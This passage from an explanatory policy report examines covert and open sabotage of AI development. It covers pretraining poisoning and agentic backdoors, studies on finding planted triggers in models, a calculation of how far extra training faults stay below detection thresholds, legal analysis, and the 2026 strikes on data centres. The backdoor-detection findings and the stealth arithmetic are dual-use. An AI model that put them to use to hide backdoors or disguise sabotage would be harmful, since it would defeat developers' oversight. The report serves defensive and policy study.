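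*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addressed this last limitation. It tested models trained as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and the hidden behaviour was a harmful action instead of gibberish. The backdoor survived every stage of training when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the original data. With 2,500 planted documents among 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single run with a fairly small model. Reaching 0.1 percent would take about 200 times as much planted text, or half a million documents of the same length. Planting that many secretly is a much larger operation than planting 250, so the trade-off between secrecy and effect seems to hold here too, at least for behaviours that matter.

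A backdoor also does little to slow a rival down, because the model finishes training on schedule and works well until somebody gives it the cue. Its main effect is to make users distrust the model. Major Aaron Conti, an American military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should poison rivals' military AI because officers who distrust their systems hesitate or go back to slower methods. He warns that rivals could do the same to American systems, many of which rely on public or foreign data. If a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner could also blame the United States.

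Delaney notes that China could also simply claim to have planted a backdoor in an American model, and the developer would struggle to disprove it. A country that plants poisoned text on the public internet also risks having its own companies train on it.

### Looking for a planted behaviour

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 models with known backdoors to test whether a defender could find the backdoors. They assumed the defender could inspect the finished model and knew what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three automated search methods never found the cue that activates the backdoor, though they did find other phrases that made the model misbehave.

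The researchers did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 candidate words, ranked them by how much misbehaviour each caused, and found the real cue wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had put the real cue on the list. An actual defender would have to think of it, which is possible for a single word but much harder for a phrase, a style of writing or a subject. No method found every backdoor, although some tampered models showed other oddities, such as being unusually easy to persuade to break their rules.

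Another approach is to let a suspect model write freely and hope that it repeats some of the text used to poison it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter. The paper's method, which compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of another model, made this output stand out. In a Chinese model, the largest anomaly the method found concerned politically sensitive topics, and the researchers concluded that the developer had deliberately trained the model to censor them. A test like this can show that a model treats a subject strangely, but not whether a saboteur or the developer was responsible.

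*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines models with up to 24 billion parameters whose backdoors made them switch language in response to a hidden cue. In each model, between three and six of the ten components that responded most to the cue were also among the ten that normally control the output language. The researchers hope this overlap will help defenders know where to look, but it also means defenders may not find a separate part to remove.

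*ToxScreen* deliberately excluded advantages that developers have when checking their own models. A developer usually still has the training data and can compare copies of the model saved at different times. Secretly poisoning a well-run project is therefore riskier for the saboteur than these tests suggest. The tests roughly match the situation of someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

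### How much extra trouble could pass unnoticed

A saboteur who wants to slow a training run rather than alter the model has to cause faults, and engineers already expect many of them. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or 7.76 a day. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The machines are now old, but the figures give a rough idea of how many extra faults could go unnoticed among ordinary failures.

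Assume that faults occur at random and independently, and that engineers know the normal rate. Over T days they expect 7.76T interruptions, and the usual random variation (one standard deviation) is the square root of that number. If sabotage raises the rate by a fraction f, it adds 7.76fT interruptions on average. The extra faults reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

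7.76fT = 2√(7.76T), or T = 4 / (7.76f²).

Because f is squared, halving the extra faults lets the saboteur stay hidden four times as long. Meta said that training was productive more than 90 percent of the time, so we can estimate the damage by assuming that interruptions took up a full 10 percent and that each wasted the same amount of time.

| Rise in interruptions | Time until the rise stands out | Delay added to 54 days of training |
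|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 52 days | about half a day |
| 25 percent | about 8 days | about a day and a half |
| 50 percent | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| 100 percent | about half a day | about a week |

A saboteur who wanted to stay below the threshold for nearly the whole period could therefore delay Meta by about half a day. Doubling the interruptions would delay it by a week, but engineers could notice the change within the first day. To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's second step this way, the saboteur would need about 60 interruptions a day, roughly eight times the normal rate, and would have to keep that up while engineers looked for the cause.

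The assumptions favour the defender in some ways. Real faults come in clusters, for example when a batch of parts is bad or a cooling system fails, so the count varies more than it does in this model. Engineers starting a new data centre don't know its normal fault rate. Two standard deviations is also a fairly low threshold. Chance alone will exceed it about one time in 40, and waiting for three would take more than twice as long. But larger systems produce more faults to count. If 100,000 chips failed at the same rate as Meta's, engineers would see about 47 interruptions a day, and a 10 percent rise would stand out in little more than a week.

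The calculation covers only faults that interrupt training. It would not count a fault that quietly made the model worse, though developers might notice one in the performance measurements they take throughout the run. If the count rose, engineers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a bad batch of chips, before they suspected a person, let alone a government.

### Accident, crime or a foreign state

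A week of outages in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell sabotage from accident. Between 11 and 17 November, according to the Associated Press, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The timing looked suspicious, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

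Some of the trouble may have come from efforts to improve security. AI systems have been finding many software flaws, and organisations have been hurrying to repair them, which can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's outage. An AI developer that saw more failures after rushing out a security update would also struggle to identify the cause, and sabotage in the same week would be much harder to notice.

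Criminals add to the uncertainty. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to the news site CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or access to better ones that had been resold illegally. The agency said the methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent. When many groups can mount a competent attack, the quality of an attack is weaker evidence of who was behind it. A state can also hire criminals or hide its own attacks among theirs.

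The British agency thought, however, that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Gekker and colleagues write that the American government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it publicly. They also note that the United States has no declared policy on how it would respond to the sabotage of an AI company. A foreign government could therefore expect to be identified and still doubt that the United States would respond.

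No government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state sabotaged a frontier training run. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. States may not yet fear their rivals' projects enough, or they may prefer to steal from those projects, and sabotage would make theft harder. A victim might also have mistaken an attack for a fault or kept quiet about it. Judging by the calculation from Meta's figures, any sabotage that slowed a run and passed for bad luck probably delayed it only a little.

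### The law on sabotaging AI training

The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses for AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which summarises their 2024 book chapter, they say they are not recommending it. They conclude that data poisoning would probably not be a use of force under the UN Charter. Sabotage that physically destroyed equipment would come closer to being one, and many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, though no state has officially said so.

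In their view, whether data poisoning would break the rule against intervention depends on whether it was coercive, which they judge by what the saboteur wants to achieve. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China, that could be coercion, but a carefully limited operation might not be. If this reasoning is sound, it applies equally to Chinese operations against American companies.

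MAIM is hard to reconcile with this test. Its purpose is to make another state give up a line of research, and a state is normally free to decide its own technology policy. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated an attempt to force a change of policy as the core of unlawful intervention. Sabotage that a government announced in advance as a way to make its rival stop would therefore be easier to call coercive than sabotage that merely caused unexplained delays. Making the threat clearer may strengthen deterrence, but it also weakens MAIM's legal position.

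Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage superintelligence "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments begin to understand the danger.

Existing law gives little support for sabotaging rival AI projects. Corn and Jensen think that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so it would not justify self-defence. In most cases it would not be an unlawful intervention either, so sabotage could not be excused as a proportionate response to an earlier wrong. A real and immediate plan to use superintelligence against another country might change this, but a government would have to prove that the plan existed. The government would have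 much the same trouble finding that evidence as deciding when to attack if a private company ran the project in secret.

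## Open attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran, Russia and Ukraine openly attacked data centres in 2026, while no secret sabotage of a frontier training run has come to light. Each government acknowledged its attacks and gave a reason, so attribution was easy. The damage is also easier to measure than damage from secret sabotage, because the companies had to tell customers what had stopped working.

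### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage. Another drone came down near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that site.

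Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware reports in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem suffered significant disruption, according to NDTV.

*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The American military does buy cloud services from Amazon, but there is no public evidence that it used these buildings. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, notes that the military's cloud contractors must normally keep military data in the United States or on American military premises.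 If armed forces did use the Gulf sites, they were more likely running AI systems there than storing data, according to the analysis, because a nearby computer responds faster. In the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, a Georgia Tech researcher suggests that Iran may also have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties with Washington.

The strikes are known to have disrupted ordinary services such as banking and food delivery, but nobody outside the armed forces involved knows whether they interrupted any military AI.

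In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain was worse than Amazon had designed its services to withstand, because it affected several zones. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes had seriously impaired only one zone there. A later drone attack may explain the difference, but the evidence for that attack comes mainly from social media posts. More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment and had given no date for restoring full service.

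Iran hit data centres in this war, and SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, cites reports that American and Israeli forces did too, striking at least two in Tehran.

### The threat to Stargate UAE

Ten days after the strikes on Amazon, Iran's Tasnim news agency warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. Iran also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the campus was planned to cover ten square miles but is now reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

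If the Emirates shrinks or moves the campus because of Iran's threat, the threat will have affected frontier AI more than the drones did. Investors can respond to a public threat before any attack. But a project of this size also depends on financing and American export licences, so a change of plan would not prove that Iran had caused it.

### Russian strikes on Kyiv and Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

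Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. On 25 September it damaged a Datagroup centre in a Kyiv office building, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day an attack shut down a Cosmonova centre and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost internet access during the campaign. Ukraine's prime minister said Russian attacks had damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv that month, according to Pervak of Radio Svoboda.

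Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported that the ministry claimed strikes on two other companies' centres in Kyiv and said they had provided internet services to the Ukrainian armed forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia was trying to weaken Ukraine's economy because Russian forces were doing badly on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

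In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Ukraine called this retaliation for Russia's strikes on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). Two of the three housed supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models.

| Site | Night of the attack | Damage | Supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
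| Sasovo | 7–8 October | shut down completely | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | 8–9 October | partly disabled | none reported |
| Vladimir | 10–11 October | shut down completely | Galushkin |

Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Within days Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Ukraine hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte as well.

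The Yandex and Sberbank sites made up about 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 10 November Yandex had restored access to about 97 percent of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes, and said the rest was permanently lost. Most services were working again, but the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

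### What happened to Russia's AI computers

The effect on Yandex's AI work is disputed. Four computing specialists interviewed by the news site T-invariant were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. In the article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), they explain that the company cools its servers with outside air. Soot conducts electricity, so smoke drawn in by the fans could cause short circuits even in machines the fire never reached. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

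On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, where they would go on training AI models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex knows the condition of its machines, but it has customers and shareholders to reassure. The specialists had less reason to play down the damage, but they based their assessment on the cooling system. Even by the company's account, the computers were still offline more than two weeks after the attacks.

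If Yandex did move the machines, some AI hardware can be moved out of its building. But these machines are small by current standards. When they entered the world rankings in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 Nvidia chips in total, about a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. Moving a frontier developer's chips would be much harder, because few other places could supply enough power and cooling for them.

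The strikes made little difference to the international AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites an estimate by a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Russia was already short of chips, electricity and engineers. The attack on the unfinished Sberbank site looks most like an attempt to limit future computing power, since the site had no customers to disrupt. But Ukraine had for months been attacking infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, so the strike also fits a campaign against the economy.

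### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever started it. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and attacking it offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, as the Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* notes. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but customary law imposes the same test on them.

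An attacker has to apply the test to each site, not to the company that owns it. Amazon's contract with the American military does not make every Amazon data centre a target. A centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI for planning attacks would qualify, but one that trained a military model before the war and no longer supports it would not. A site training a general-purpose model is a harder case. The developer might later sell the model to both armies and schools, but a possible military use is not enough.

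An attacker must treat a site as civilian if there is doubt about its status. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had struck Amazon data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it.

Many data centres serve both civilian and military customers. On the prevailing view, military use of part of a building can make the whole building a lawful target. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts damage to civilian servers inside a building that is itself a lawful target towards this harm, but the United States and Israel don't. The Committee also expects the attacker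 to consider less destructive methods, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the military users, so in wartime the law can favour hacking a data centre over bombing it.

Inconvenience to civilians does not count in this calculation, so Iran would not have had to consider people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, but it would have had to consider foreseeable deaths if a hospital lost a vital service. States disagree about whether data counts as civilian property in its own right, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

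Backups also affect proportionality. If an army keeps the same data at three centres, destroying one gains the attacker little, so less civilian harm would be enough to make the attack unlawful. In practice, an attacker may not know what it is hitting. Cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where they run each client's work, and that work can move between sites, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains.

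The defending side must also take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as keeping military data away from civilian services. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

Just Security concludes that Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites were unlawful if armed forces were not using the sites and were not almost certain to do so, but that too little is public to settle the question. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) goes further and calls the strikes likely war crimes. The lack of public evidence counts against Iran, because an attacker needs good information before it strikes. In late April, UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) still found no public information on military use of the sites.

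Russia's stated reason at least addresses the legal test, because an army's internet connection can contribute to military action. Ukraine's stated reason, retaliation, does not address it, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that each Yandex site served the Russian military. Its case may be strongest at Sasovo, where The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the data centre is inside a machine-tool plant. The plant could itself be a lawful target if it supplies arms factories. The 21 strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries raised a similar problem. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns that justifying such a campaign by a company's economic importance treats the whole business as a military target.

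### Applying the evidence to a rival's training site

Data centres were easy to hit, and relatively simple drones put several out of action. The largest can be the size of small cities, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to defend. Repairs took months, compared with an estimate of about half a day, based on Meta's figures, for sabotage disguised as bad luck.

But most of the data survived, and many customers moved elsewhere. An AI developer with saved copies of its model could also move only if it had enough chips at other sites. A bank needs a modest number of servers, but few companies have enough idle chips for a frontier training run. Bombing one large site could therefore delay a developer for months, or for much less time if it had a comparable site.

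None of the attacks shows that a government would attack a data centre in peacetime, as the MAIM proposal envisages. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war and attacked data centres along with many other targets. The Emirates is a partial exception because it was not fighting Iran until Iran attacked it, but Iran hit the data centres there during a much larger bombardment that had begun the day before.

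Ukraine struck data centres in Russia, a nuclear power, but Russia had been waging a full-scale war against Ukraine for more than four years, and Ukraine had already attacked many other sites there. An American or Chinese leader who wanted to bomb the other country's training site would first have to decide whether to start a war between nuclear powers, and no government that attacked a data centre in 2026 faced that decision.
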